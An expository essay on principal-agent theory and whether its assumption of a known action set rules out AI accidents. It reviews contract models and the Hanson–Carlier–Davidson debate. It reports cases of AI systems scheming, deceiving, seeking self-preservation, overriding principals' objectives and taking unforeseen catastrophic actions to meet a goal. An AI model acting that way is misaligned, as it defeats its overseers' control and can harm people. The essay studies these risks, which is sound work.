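# Known action sets and bounded agent capability in principal-agent models, and whether AI systems fit them

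## The principal-agent model and its list of actions

The principal-agent model is economists' standard way of studying delegation. One party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has his own aims (by custom, the principal is "she" and the agent "he"). The principal sees the result but not what the agent did, and because luck also affects the result, she cannot simply infer his actions from it. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Hart and Holmstrom's survey, *The theory of contracts*, gives the examples of workers and firms, managers and owners, doctors and patients, and a government taxing its citizens. Computer scientists have recently applied the model to software. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) consider a brand that pays an AI agent for marketing content according to profit or audience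 engagement, instead of the subscription or price per unit of text it would pay today.

People disagree about whether the principal-agent model suits AI systems. Much of the disagreement concerns the model's assumption that the principal has a complete list of the things the agent could do. Critics say this assumption excludes AI accidents from the start.

The principal uses a contract, which the parties fix in advance, to pay the agent according to observed output. Pay cannot depend on the agent's action because the principal never sees it. Output must be verifiable as well as visible so that the parties can enforce the contract. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add the condition that the principal will not alter the contract later, even if both sides would gain from the change.

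In a simple example, a task's output is worth either 200 or nothing. If the agent works, he succeeds half the time, and his effort costs him 25. If he idles, he bears no cost and never succeeds. He would collect a flat wage and idle, so the principal instead pays him an amount w when output is 200 and nothing otherwise. Working then earns him w/2 − 25 on average and idling earns him 0, so he is willing to work once w reaches 50. At that pay, the principal expects output worth 100, pays the agent 25 on average and keeps 75. The agent is indifferent between working and idling, and economists assume that he then chooses the action the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues defend this convention on the ground that a tiny increase in pay would make him strictly prefer to work.

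In this example the agent gets nothing after a failure but owes nothing either, because limited liability prevents his pay from falling below zero. Without that rule, and with an agent who does not mind risk, the principal could sell him the whole project. He would pay her 75 whatever happened and keep all the output. Working would leave him 100 − 25 − 75 = 0, so he would be just willing to accept, and she would have her 75 whether he worked, idled or took an action she didn't know existed. Limited liability rules this out, since an agent without savings cannot pay 75 after a failure. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, relied on a different friction. His agent dislikes risk, so making him bear all the variation in output is costly, and the principal has to balance incentives against insurance. Either friction keeps her from making the agent bear the full consequences of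 his actions, so her payoff depends on which action he picks.

### The problem in symbols

Economists leave out the physical description of an action and keep only what bears on payoffs. In the notation of Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, an action is a pair (F, c), where F is a probability distribution over outputs and c is the cost to the agent. Working in the example is the pair "half 200, half 0; cost 25". The action set A contains all the actions the agent can in fact take. Write y for output, w(y) for the pay that goes with it, and E_F for an average over outputs drawn from F. If the agent could get 0 elsewhere, the principal chooses the contract w, and the action (F, c) she wants from him, so as to maximise

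E_F[y − w(y)]

subject to three conditions:

- Acceptance: E_F[w(y)] − c ≥ 0. The agent does at least as well as he would by refusing.
- Incentive: E_F[w(y)] − c ≥ E_F′[w(y)] − c′ for every other action (F′, c′) in A. He prefers the intended action to each alternative.
- Limited liability: w(y) ≥ 0 for every output y.

Holmstrom's 1979 program has the same structure, but uses utility functions in place of money because his agent is risk-averse. The principal maximises her expected utility while guaranteeing the agent a minimum and taking into account that he will choose whatever is best for himself within A, "the set of all possible actions". Both parties agree on the probabilities. Hart and Holmstrom also state explicitly that the principal and agent agree on the distribution of chance events, the technology that turns actions into output, and the utility and cost functions.

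The modeler must assume all of this before calculating the best contract. Holmstrom's example is a machine repairman whose effort a sets the expected time until the machine breaks down. The running time follows an exponential distribution with mean a, and the effort gives him a disutility of a². With Holmstrom's numbers, if the owner could observe effort, the best contract would pay the repairman a flat 1/4 for effort of 1. When effort is hidden, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)² for a running time of x, effort falls to 1/2, and Holmstrom's measure of joint welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16. The square in the payment formula comes from the assumed exponential distribution and the repairman's assumed utility from money. A different distribution would give a different formula. The repairman can choose only how hard to work. He cannot, for example, tamper with the clock that records the running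 time, because the model does not include that action.

Towards the end of the paper, Holmstrom calls the basic model "very primitive" in many respects, and complains in particular that its agent knows no more than the principal when he acts. He relaxes this assumption by letting the agent learn something about his task after signing the contract and before choosing an action. The principal does not see what the agent learns, but she knows what he might learn and how likely each possibility is, and she plans for what he will do in each case. Hart and Holmstrom show that such cases fit the original format, since a plan of the form "if I learn this, I will do that" again amounts to choosing a probability distribution over outputs.

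### From the list to the contract

The incentive condition is the hard part of the mathematics because it contains one inequality for every other action the agent might take. When effort is continuous, there are infinitely many. Early papers replaced them with a single condition from calculus, which requires that a small change from the intended effort level bring the agent no gain. The economist James Mirrlees showed that this is not generally valid. An agent may gain nothing from working slightly less but a good deal from switching to a very different level of effort, and a contract that deters only small changes will not prevent that. Hart and Holmstrom examine the conditions under which the replacement is valid and find them very restrictive and "economically rather peculiar". Checking only small changes in effort can therefore produce the wrong contract even when every action is on the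 list.

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, offered another procedure, which works if the agent's attitude to gambles over income does not depend on the action he takes. It first finds, for each action, the cheapest pay scheme that would get the agent to choose it. This is a convex programming problem, a type that standard methods solve reliably. It then picks the action that leaves the most for the principal after pay. Dütting and colleagues explain that when the list of actions is finite and both parties are risk-neutral, the first step becomes one linear program per action.

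Their worked example has three possible outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal, and three actions. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and always yields 0. Moderate effort costs him 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 4. High effort costs him 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 6.

If the principal pays the agent nothing, he does nothing and she earns nothing. Moderate effort requires an expected payment of 1, which equals his cost, and leaves her 3. High effort costs him 2. A payment of 2.40 whenever the outcome is 7 would cover that on average, but he would choose moderate effort instead, because the same contract would pay him an average of 1.20 for effort that costs him only 1. She has to raise the payment to 3 to make high effort as good for him as moderate effort. Her expected payment is then 2.50 and she keeps 3.50,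 which is more than the 3 she keeps under moderate effort, so the best contract pays 3 when the outcome is 7 and nothing otherwise.

The agent's expected pay under this contract is 2.50 and his cost is 2, so his expected payoff is 0.50, although he would have accepted zero. This surplus is an agency rent, meaning that the agent earns more than the least he would accept because his action or his information is hidden. Hart and Holmstrom connect such rents with limits on the agent's wealth, because a principal who cannot punish the agent enough to make him work can only offer extra rewards for good outcomes. In this case the rent exists because moderate effort is on the list of actions. If it were removed from the list, a payment of 2.40 would be enough and the agent would earn no rent.

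Each listed alternative adds an inequality to the linear program, so the solution is the cheapest contract that deters the listed alternatives. It may also deter an unlisted action, but only by chance. The list also determines which actions the principal can induce at all. Dütting and colleagues cite a 1991 theorem of Hermalin and Katz that no contract can induce an action if some mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. An action that seems possible to induce when the list is short may therefore be impossible to induce once the missing actions are included.

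### Forecasting the agent's choice

Besides having a complete list of actions, the principal has to work out which one the agent will choose, and economists assume that she gets this right. Holmstrom says in a footnote that, given the contract, the principal knows what action a rational agent will take according to the model. Hart and Holmstrom say that because she knows the agent's preferences, she also knows what he will do, even though she cannot observe it. They add that she learns nothing about his action from the output, since she already knew what it would be. Pay still varies with output to maintain his incentive. In this literature, then, a "hidden action" is one that the principal cannot see but can predict correctly.

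To predict the agent's choice, the principal has to solve his problem herself. In the examples so far, that takes two or three comparisons. If each item in A is a whole strategy that specifies a response to everything the agent might learn along the way, the number of comparisons can be enormous. Assuming she can identify the strategy he prefers then means assuming she reasons as well as he does. That assumption can fail even when her list is perfect, just as a beginner at chess can know every legal move and still be unable to predict what a master will play.

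Small errors in the inputs can also make the forecast wrong. In the example with outputs of 0 and 200, if working costs the agent 26 rather than the 25 the principal believed, her payment of 50 leaves him with an expected loss of 1 if he works. He therefore idles, and she gets nothing instead of the 75 she expected. Dütting and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of optimal contracts, which depend on perfect knowledge of costs and probabilities and are sensitive to slight changes in them. The cheapest contract that induces an action is this sensitive because it pays the agent only just enough to choose that action, which leaves no margin for error.

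### An action missing from the list

The payment is still 50 and the correct cost is still 25, but the agent now has a third action that the principal does not know about. He can submit an old piece of work at no cost to himself, and one time in twenty it passes as a success and is worth the full 200 to her. Under her contract, the three actions compare as follows.

| Action | Chance of 200 | Cost to agent | Agent's expected payoff | Principal's expected payoff |
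|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 50% | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Idle | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send in old work (unlisted) | 5% | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The agent prefers a payoff of 2.5 to 0, so it submits the old work. The principal calculated correctly from the list she had, but she receives a tenth of what she expected.

A payment of 51 would not have been enough to change the agent's choice, because he would earn 0.50 from working and 2.55 from the old work. He returns to working when w/2 − 25 reaches w/20, at a payment of about 55.56. Had the principal known of the action, she would have paid that much, kept about 72.2 and left the agent a rent of about 2.8. The action's existence therefore costs her less than 3, while her ignorance of it costs her about 65 more.

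The damage is no smaller if the unlisted action rarely succeeds. Suppose the old work passes only once in a thousand tries. At a payment of 50, it earns the agent an expected 0.05, which is still more than the zero he gets from working, and the principal's expected payoff falls to 0.15. Because the contract leaves the agent no net gain from working, he will prefer any free action with some chance of success, and the lower that chance, the less the principal gets.

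Omissions can also work in her favour. If the agent knew an unlisted method that succeeded nine times in ten for the same cost of 25, he would use it, and her payoff would rise to 135. The standard calculation assumes that the list is complete, so she cannot use it to predict whether an omission will help or hurt her.

### Why economists accept the assumptions

The first reason for these assumptions is that they make the problem solvable. Hart and Holmstrom describe the core of contract theory as an optimisation problem, and remark that methods for optimisation are much more advanced than those for finding an equilibrium among competing parties. When A and the agent's preferences are fixed, the principal can calculate what to do.

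The answers have been useful, though seldom for setting actual pay. Holmstrom's main theorem in the 1979 paper shows that, under his assumptions, basing a contract on an additional signal, such as a supervisor's report, can make both parties better off exactly when the signal carries some information about the agent's action that output alone does not. He also used the model to explain deductibles in accident insurance. An insured driver can affect the chance of an accident, so the best policy leaves part of the loss with him. Hart and Holmstrom use the signal result to explain why firms judge managers against others in the same industry, whose results show how much of a good year was luck. These conclusions don't require exact probabilities, and a rough list of actions is enough to explain why deductibles exist. A rough list is a bigger problem for someone who has to set an actual payment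 and will lose 65 by getting it wrong.

They also suit the work that economists had in mind. Owners of machines have dealt with many repairmen, and insurers hold long records of how people drive. In such jobs, the tasks and the ways of doing them badly are familiar, and most of those ways come down to making too little effort. A model in which the agent chooses only how much effort to make leaves out other actions, but most of them have happened before, and the principal can correct the contract the next time.

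The economists who built the model had doubts about it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recounts a move away from models "narrowly focused on pay for performance" and towards ones in which employees have several tasks and firms use much besides money to direct them. Hart and Holmstrom had earlier identified the main problem with the basic model: its optimal contracts respond to the slightest change in what can be inferred about the action from output, while real contracts are much simpler and more uniform. They argued that a real incentive scheme has to perform well in a wider range of circumstances than the model specifies, and that intricate schemes do worse the more options the agent has. Carroll took up that problem by modelling a principal who knows only some of the agent's actions, and found that the contract with the best worst case pays a fixed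 share of output.

An example from Mirrlees, which Hart and Holmstrom discuss, shows how much a result can depend on one missing option. Output is the agent's effort plus a random error with a bell-shaped distribution. The principal can come as close as she likes to the ideal result, the one she would get if she could watch the agent, by paying a flat wage for nearly every outcome and imposing a severe penalty for extremely bad ones. Very low output is such strong evidence of shirking that the threat keeps the agent working, though the penalty is rarely imposed. Hart and Holmstrom reject the scheme because it rests on the "unrealistic assumption that one knows exactly the parameters of the problem". They then add one option to the agent's list by supposing that the principal pays at the end of the week and that the agent can see his output during the week and adjust his effort. The agent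 now waits to see whether he needs to work at all, and his effort becomes erratic and, on average, low.

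## The argument that these assumptions exclude AI accidents from the start

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the fears of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, do not fit the large principal-agent literature, most of it in economics, on how delegation fails. Christiano expected machine learning to make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than the things people really want, until human intentions no longer decided where society was heading. He also thought that systems which seek influence for themselves might come to dominate, and that people could then lose control suddenly.

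Hanson thought that losses from delegation probably grow in proportion to its benefits. If people delegate twice as much and get twice the value, they lose about twice as much to agents who do not do quite what they want, and the agents' rents double too, but both sides still gain. Christiano forecast that the losses would outgrow the gains and leave people worse off than before, but Hanson knew of no support for this in the literature. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when more of the agent's information and actions are hidden, when results are noisier, when the parties are more impatient or averse to risk, and when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things equal. Hanson pointed out that their models usually assume perfectly rational, "infinitely smart" agents and still produce modest rents and failures. He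 asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse, on average, with more capable candidates to choose from.

The fullest answer is *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, which Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published on the online forum LessWrong in 2020. They took Hanson to believe that the literature is strong evidence against very high rents. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never said so, and repeated his original, weaker claim that "the burden of 'proof' (really argument) should lie on those" who think the AI case "radically different from most found in our large and robust agency literatures". A critic can meet that burden by showing that AI accidents fall outside the cases economists have studied, without showing that disaster is likely.

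### The reply in five steps

Carlier and Davidson first asked Christiano whether his forecast implied enormous rents, and he said it did not. On his view, AI systems earn ordinary rents and grow rich and influential as a class. The main harm comes later, when people have lost much of their influence over the future or come into conflict with the systems they enriched. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. Agency models cover how much an agent can earn from a task but not what the agent does with the money afterwards, so Christiano's forecast is compatible with the agency literature Hanson cites.

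The argument about action sets concerns a different forecast, which Carlier and Davidson associate with the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Following the researcher Ben Garfinkel, they call it the risk of "accidents". A single AI system becomes far more capable than any other in a short time. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way that violates what they meant, in the extreme case with catastrophic results for civilisation. Here the harm occurs while the agent is carrying out the task it was given, so principal-agent models ought to apply. Carlier and Davidson argue that they reveal very little about it:

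1. The vast majority of principal-agent models give the principal perfect knowledge of the agent's action set.
2. In an accident, the agent takes a harmful action that the principal did not know it could take.
3. The models therefore exclude accidents by assumption, and the modest losses in them are no evidence that accidents are unlikely.
4. Economists could add the principal's unawareness to a model, but the bad outcome would then follow directly from what they had added.
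5. Very few models have an agent who is more capable than the principal, as AI accidents do.

The argument depends mainly on the inference that a model without accidents cannot show that accidents are rare. Similarly, a model in which depositors never withdraw early cannot show how often bank runs happen. The remark about unawareness is meant to rule out the obvious fix, and the remark about capability would count against Hanson even if every principal had a complete list of the agent's possible actions.

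Carlier and Davidson also write that an AI agent's action set will expand as it becomes more intelligent, because it thinks of new ways to reach its goals. The risk of an accident is large when some of those new actions serve the agent's goals but harm the principal, and she has not thought of them. A list of actions that was complete when the principal wrote it may therefore become incomplete as the agent improves.

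### A machine that repairs the oceans

The example comes from a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a machine to counter ocean acidification caused by higher levels of carbon dioxide. The machine develops a catalyst that sets off a rapid chemical reaction between the ocean and the atmosphere. The oceans recover, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people slowly suffocate.

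Carlier and Davidson put a slightly misremembered version of this, in which the task was to cut carbon dioxide, to the microeconomist Daniel Garrett. He replied that such a model is easy to write down. In it, the principal rewards the agent for cutting carbon dioxide and thinks that capturing carbon is the only way to do so. If she overlooks another reaction that would indirectly kill everyone, "she could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to this kind of unawareness because the conclusion is so immediate. He also warned against reading the literature as claiming that such incentives "cannot happen".

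We can put the example into the standard model with some invented numbers. The designers give the machine a reward of w if the acidity returns to normal and nothing otherwise. They know of one method, spreading lime, which works half the time and uses resources worth 25 to the machine. The catalyst, which they have not thought of, always works and uses resources worth 10. The machine's expected payoff is w/2 − 25 from lime and w − 10 from the catalyst. The catalyst is better for it by w/2 + 15, which is positive for any reward.

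A somewhat larger payment would have led the agent who submitted old work to do the intended work instead. Here, a larger reward makes the catalyst even more attractive relative to lime, because the catalyst succeeds more often and so earns the reward more often. By the theorem of Hermalin and Katz, no reward based on acidity alone can make the machine choose lime, because using the catalyst half the time and idling the other half would restore the oceans as often as spreading lime, at an average cost of only 5.

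The designers have overlooked the drop in oxygen as well as the catalyst that causes it. In the basic model, output includes everything the principal cares about apart from what she pays, but the machine's reward depends on acidity and not on oxygen. If the reward also fell to zero whenever oxygen levels dropped, using the catalyst would leave the machine with a loss of 10, and the machine would spread lime for any reward above 50. Designers who thought of oxygen would therefore be safe from the catalyst even if they had never thought of it.

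Carlier and Davidson quote the AI scientist Yann LeCun as saying that harmful actions "are easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". They answer that if LeCun built a superintelligent system on this principle, no agency model could show whether his terms covered every case. A modeler can calculate the consequences of either possibility, but needs other evidence to determine which is true.

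### Are the models as limited as the argument says?

Few economists would dispute that the standard models give the principal a complete list of the agent's possible actions. Beyond contracts, the standard model of decision-making also "tacitly assumes" that people have a complete description of all the relevant contingencies and choices in mind, as Ostrizek (2014) writes in *Essays on contract theory with unawareness*. People in these models can be uncertain about what will happen, but they already know everything that could happen.

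A complete list of actions also weakens Hanson's observation that economists already study infinitely smart agents. In the worked example from Dütting and colleagues, perfect reasoning only requires the agent to compare three numbers and pick the largest. An ordinary person would do the same, so extra intelligence makes no difference to what the principal loses. A commenter on Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), another reply to Hanson, suspected that the literature as a whole combines unlimited rationality with extremely limited action sets. The commenter also noted that economists would have "not found" smarter agents to be more troublesome even if nobody had ever modelled the question.

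Carlier and Davidson make their claim about "the vast majority" of models, which allows for exceptions, but they do not discuss an important one published five years earlier. In Carroll's paper, the principal has an incomplete list of the agent's possible actions and expects surprises without knowing what they will be. Carlier and Davidson consider only a principal who is either fully informed or caught by surprise.

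The description of accidents also covers two different problems. Carlier and Davidson say that a principal might fail to anticipate a harmful action because she wrongly believes the system lacks the capability, or because she does not foresee that the action satisfies the goal she set. In the first case, she may have considered the action and dismissed it. Economists would call that a false belief, and they can represent it in an ordinary model by giving her the wrong probabilities. Unawareness in the strict sense, where the possibility never occurs to her, needs different tools. Both can lead to accidents, but only unawareness lies wholly outside the standard framework.

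Unlisted actions matter to Christiano's forecast as well as to the accident forecast. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Christiano expects machine learning to let people "search over massive spaces of possible actions" for whatever scores best on an easy measure. Nobody will have listed most of those actions beforehand. Carlier and Davidson classify Christiano's forecast as a matter of ordinary rents, which is consistent with what he told them, but incomplete lists could raise the losses in his forecast too.

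### Whether a model with unawareness is worth building

Carlier and Davidson give three reasons for doubting that better models would help. The first is Garrett's point that the results are too direct to be interesting. They cite a model in which an employer does not know that her worker can inflate his short-run performance in ways that reduce her later profits. The worker gains by doing this and the employer loses, as anyone would expect from the set-up. The second reason is that people who argue about accidents mostly disagree about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a modeler has to assume an answer before starting. The third is that nobody knows which actions a superintelligent system would have, so any action set would be speculative.

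Hanson disputed this part of the reply in the discussion, arguing that real delegation is no doubt already full of unawareness. Employers overlook things their workers can do, and clients overlook things their lawyers can do. If models without unawareness failed to explain a big fraction of real agency problems, he argued, economists would have had good reason to build models with it. He concluded that his critics must either claim that unawareness about AI is very different in type or scale from the human kind, or accept that modelling it would be a real contribution to economics. In the second case, he thought they had a mild burden to produce such models.

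Carlier answered that the economists he had spoken to thought one learns little from the models, not that the models cannot represent real problems. He acknowledged that he might have met more disagreement if he had spoken to more economists. Hanson was unmoved, and pointed out that the conclusions of the supply and demand model also follow quite directly from its assumptions, and people still find it useful. According to another reply in the thread, accidents do require unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and past experience therefore counts against the accident forecast, although a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would naturally produce such unawareness.

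Hanson's inference from what economists have chosen to study has some force, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he needs. An employer who discovers that her workers have been sending in old work can change the contract next month. Such surprises may be common in human jobs but do too little damage to interest many theorists. This neglect is then some evidence that unawareness seldom ruins a human principal. It is poor evidence about an agent whose first unlisted action could do irreversible harm, because no such agent appears in the record. Those who say AI systems are agents of that kind have to argue for it with evidence from outside contract theory. Hanson can be right that they have to make this argument even if Carlier and Davidson are right that the existing models contribute little to it.

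His argument about simple models is stronger. Garrett's conclusion follows immediately because Garrett fixes both the contract and the missing action. A principal who has yet to choose a contract faces a harder problem. A higher reward would have protected her from the old work but made the catalyst more tempting. Its effect depends on how often each unlisted action succeeds and what it costs the agent. If she knows only that something may be missing, she cannot tell which case she is in, but she can still look for the contract with the best worst-case result. Carroll's answer is to pay a fixed share of output, which most people would not guess from his assumptions. Carlier and Davidson were therefore too quick to infer from a few models of a surprised principal that dropping the complete list of actions could yield nothing useful. Their other two reasons still hold, because Carroll's theorem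 does not identify which actions an AI system has or whether one of them is catastrophic.

### The evidence that few models have a weaker principal

Carlier and Davidson rank the lack of models with a more capable agent as the most serious general difficulty in applying the literature to AI. They report that, after extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, though Hanson maintained in a separate exchange that such models exist. Takuro Yamashita, another microeconomist they consulted, said that economists could limit the principal's rationality but by and large have not, "just because of the nature of the questions that have been asked", most of which call for a limited agent. A typical model studies a firm, as the principal, that exploits its customers' mistakes. Carlier and Davidson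 also quote a review of behavioural contract theory, according to which researchers in almost all applications give the agent some psychological limitation and leave the principal fully rational.

The commenter who announced that LessWrong had curated the post praised it, but objected that much of the argument depends on papers not existing and that Carlier and Davidson do not explain how they looked for them. The commenter asked for a description of the search like those in systematic reviews, so that readers could repeat it and notice what it might have missed. The complaint is fair, since Carlier himself wrote in another exchange that he did not think his literature review was "totally thorough", and it missed Carroll's paper, which was relevant.

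Besides the search, the claim has support from Yamashita and the review, which both describe the same pattern, and Yamashita's explanation makes it believable. Hanson's figure is weaker evidence than the search. He reported that Google Scholar lists 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". One good counterexample would support his side better than this total, which shows how much economists have written about delegation but not how many papers gave the agent an advantage in reasoning.

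### Objections that have nothing to do with the list

Carlier and Davidson make several other criticisms that are easily confused with the argument about action sets. These criticisms would apply even if the principal had a perfect list of the agent's possible actions.

Carlier and Davidson also argue that the models' results are brittle. They quote a textbook, *Contract Theory*, which says that economists have obtained "very few general results" about the form of the best contract and usually have to add more structure to get a definite answer. On this view, nobody should expect a general answer to how large AI rents will be. Hanson called this a generic complaint. He wrote that thousands of critics have dismissed economic theory because its conclusions are sensitive to unproven assumptions, and that the same could be said of theory in any field. Carlier replied that he and Davidson did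 expect new agency models to be useful for estimating rents, and that they objected only to drawing conclusions from models of different situations. Hanson's reply has some force against the charge of brittleness but much less against the argument about the list of known actions, which shows that a single assumption excludes the event in dispute.

Another criticism is that rents are too narrow a measure of harm. Carlier and Davidson note that if an agent spends his earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, his rent does not include her loss. They still say that an accident would involve very high rents, and treat the rent as the principal's loss. But a rent is the agent's gain, which can be far smaller than the principal's loss. When the agent sent in old work, he gained 2.5 and the principal lost 67.5. Hanson's post has a better term for the principal's loss, "agency failure", which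 means getting less of what one wants from an agent, whether or not he earns more. Small rents in the literature would therefore be weak evidence against large accidents even if economists had included unlisted actions.

Rents also depend on conditions that AI might change. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall if copies of AI systems compete for the same work. They first wrote that agents "will" earn some rent whenever interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. They changed "will" to "could" after Wei Dai, a commenter, pointed to a standard lecture model in which both conditions hold and the agent earns no rent. The correction fits the basic model, in which the principal can leave the agent no rent by selling him the whole project.

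Armstrong objected that economists study settings in which strong institutions punish an agent who goes too far, and that nobody can count on institutions to restrain powerful AI. He answered Hanson's example of the rich child with two real child kings. Edward V of England was deposed by his "protector", Richard III, who probably had him killed, and Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, was removed by his chief administrator after 36 days. A commenter replied that these cases are weak evidence without a comparison to adult rulers, whom advisers have also overthrown. If advisers overthrew adults just as often, the child's disadvantage in wisdom made no difference.

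Failures of enforcement and missing actions can occur separately. Everyone at a medieval court knew that a regent might seize the throne, so the action was in the known set, but nobody could stop him. The machine that repairs the oceans is a case of a missing action. It breaks no agreement and does what its designers reward it for, so perfect enforcement would only guarantee that it received the reward.

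Carlier and Davidson give enforcement less weight than Armstrong does. They think contracts would remain enforceable while AI systems are about as smart as people, or where other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also think people would soon stop using systems that ignored their contracts. One commenter doubted this, because people might keep using an unreliable system as long as its benefits exceeded the losses they could see. Another suggested that designers try to set an AI system's motives directly rather than make a legal contract with it, so a system that acts on those motives automatically keeps to the "contract". Carlier agreed that doubts about enforceability do not by themselves rule out using agency models. He and Davidson also think pay need not be an obstacle, since computing power can stand in for a wage if an AI system values it. They are less hopeful about models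 in which the principal restricts the agent's actions instead of paying him, since these models assume that she can confine him.

### Recent arguments for the principal-agent framework

Researchers still recommend the framework for AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes the shift from systems that generate text and images to agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. He calls the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency "robust analytic frameworks" for confronting many of the resulting challenges. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for applying the framework to language models that work with people or with each other. It cites evidence that agents built on these models acquire their own goals, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive. An agency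 problem arises when two sides have different goals and one lacks information the other has, so the paper recommends the economists' tools. Its case study is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The paper argues that mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information, already defines the terms AI researchers recently introduced for scheming, such as "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion".

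These arguments are about the aims and information of AI agents. Neither requires, or gives reason to believe, that the principal knows everything the agent can do, so both are compatible with Carlier and Davidson's argument. Without writing down an action set, a lawyer can use the framework to ask whose instructions an AI agent should follow and who should monitor it. The lack of a known action set becomes a problem when someone uses the framework to calculate a reward, or cites the modest losses in existing models as a reason for confidence.

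Experiments can also show a conflict of interest without testing the assumed list of actions. Phelps and Ranson gave two early language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task in *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), whose abstract appears in a comment on Hanson's post. Both models overrode their principal's objectives, which is evidence that language models can have familiar agency problems. But a small task designed by the researchers is much weaker evidence about whether a model would find an action they had not imagined.

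The vocabulary of scheming does help with the list, because a designer who has read about covert subversion is no longer wholly unaware of it and can add "the system secretly works against us". But to calculate a contract she would also need the action's probabilities and its cost, and she has neither if she can describe the sabotage only in general terms. Carlier and Davidson suggest in a footnote that a more realistic principal would know there was some chance of an unanticipated catastrophic action without knowing what it was. They expect that under enough competitive pressure, perhaps in wartime, she would delegate anyway and leave humanity worse off, and they assign the problem to public economics. Yet even without competitors she would face a problem of contract design, because she would still have to choose a reward for an agent whose actions she knew she had not fully listed.

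## Degrees of knowledge about what an agent can do

Saying that a principal "knows the action set" combines several claims: she can describe every action, she knows which of them this agent has, she knows what each one costs and produces, and she is right to think that nothing is missing. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, two principals can have the same list of actions, but one takes it to be complete while the other suspects that it is not.

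Let L stand for the actions on the principal's list and A, as before, for the agent's real action set. Four cases then need separate names:

- Known set: L and A are the same, and she knows it. This is the standard assumption.
- Known odds: she can describe every action that any agent might have. She does not know which of them this agent has, but she has a probability for each possibility.
- Known gap: she knows that the agent has the actions in L. She thinks he may have others, and she has no probabilities for them.
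- Unsuspected gap: A contains actions outside L, and it has not occurred to her that anything is missing.

The agent who could submit old work shows how these cases lead to different decisions. If the principal knows he has this option, she pays about 55.56 for a success and keeps about 72.2. If she instead knows only the odds, she might put the chance that he has old work at one in ten. Paying 50 would then leave her 75 if he has none and 7.5 if he has some. The average is 68.25, which is less than 72.2, so she still pays 55.56. Paying 50 is better only if the chance is below about 4 per cent. Holmstrom's agent who learns something about his task after signing is also a case of known odds, since the principal knows what he might learn and how likely it is.

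With a known gap, the principal cannot average over the possible shortcuts because she has no probabilities for them. To deter a free shortcut that succeeds with probability p, she has to pay 25/(0.5 − p) for a success, which is the cost of working divided by what it adds to the chance of success. She has to pay 62.50 if the shortcut works one time in ten, and 250 if it works four times in ten, which is more than the output is worth. No payment she can afford deters every possible shortcut, and she cannot tell which ones are unlikely enough to ignore. She needs another standard for choosing a contract, such as Carroll's, which selects the contract with the best worst case.

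If a principal's list of the agent's possible actions has a gap she doesn't suspect, she pays 50 and expects to keep 75. She would make the same calculation with the same confidence if the list were complete, so she cannot tell whether it is complete by examining her own beliefs.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, give a way to distinguish failing to foresee an event from assigning it a probability of zero. If someone has not foreseen an event, the empty remark that it might or might not happen can change her decision. A principal who has considered old work and ruled it out learns nothing from hearing that the agent might or might not have some, but one who had never thought of it may raise the payment at once. They add that someone who has not foreseen an event could usually have thought of it with more time, but did not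 have it in mind when she chose.

### Knowing that something is missing

In standard models of knowledge, anyone who does not know a fact knows that she does not know it. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a basketball fan who has not heard how Vancouver did against Sacramento. He knows all the teams, so he can go through the pairs and notice that he lacks this result. But if the league is about to open a franchise in Toulouse, and the idea has never crossed his mind, he does not know about it and does not know that he doesn't. Standard models cannot represent this second case because they use a single list of possible situations as both the modeler's description of the world and the person's own. To represent someone who is unaware of a possibility, a model has to give that person a shorter list than the modeler's.

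A person can know that there is something she has not thought of without being able to say what it is. This awareness of unawareness lies between the fan's ignorance of Toulouse and his ignorance of the Sacramento result. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, built a logic that can express it. In their logic, a person can know that some fact has escaped her even though there is no particular fact that she knows has escaped her.

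A person may also know a little about the thing she cannot describe. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) describes a buyer who has read a magazine article about quantum computers. She knows that they factor integers faster than ordinary computers, but she has never heard of the qubit states they depend on. In Halpern and Piermont's terms, she is aware of the concept but unaware of a property that defines it. She can still know that some property separates quantum computers from ordinary ones, reason about what follows from having it, and want a quantum computer for that reason.

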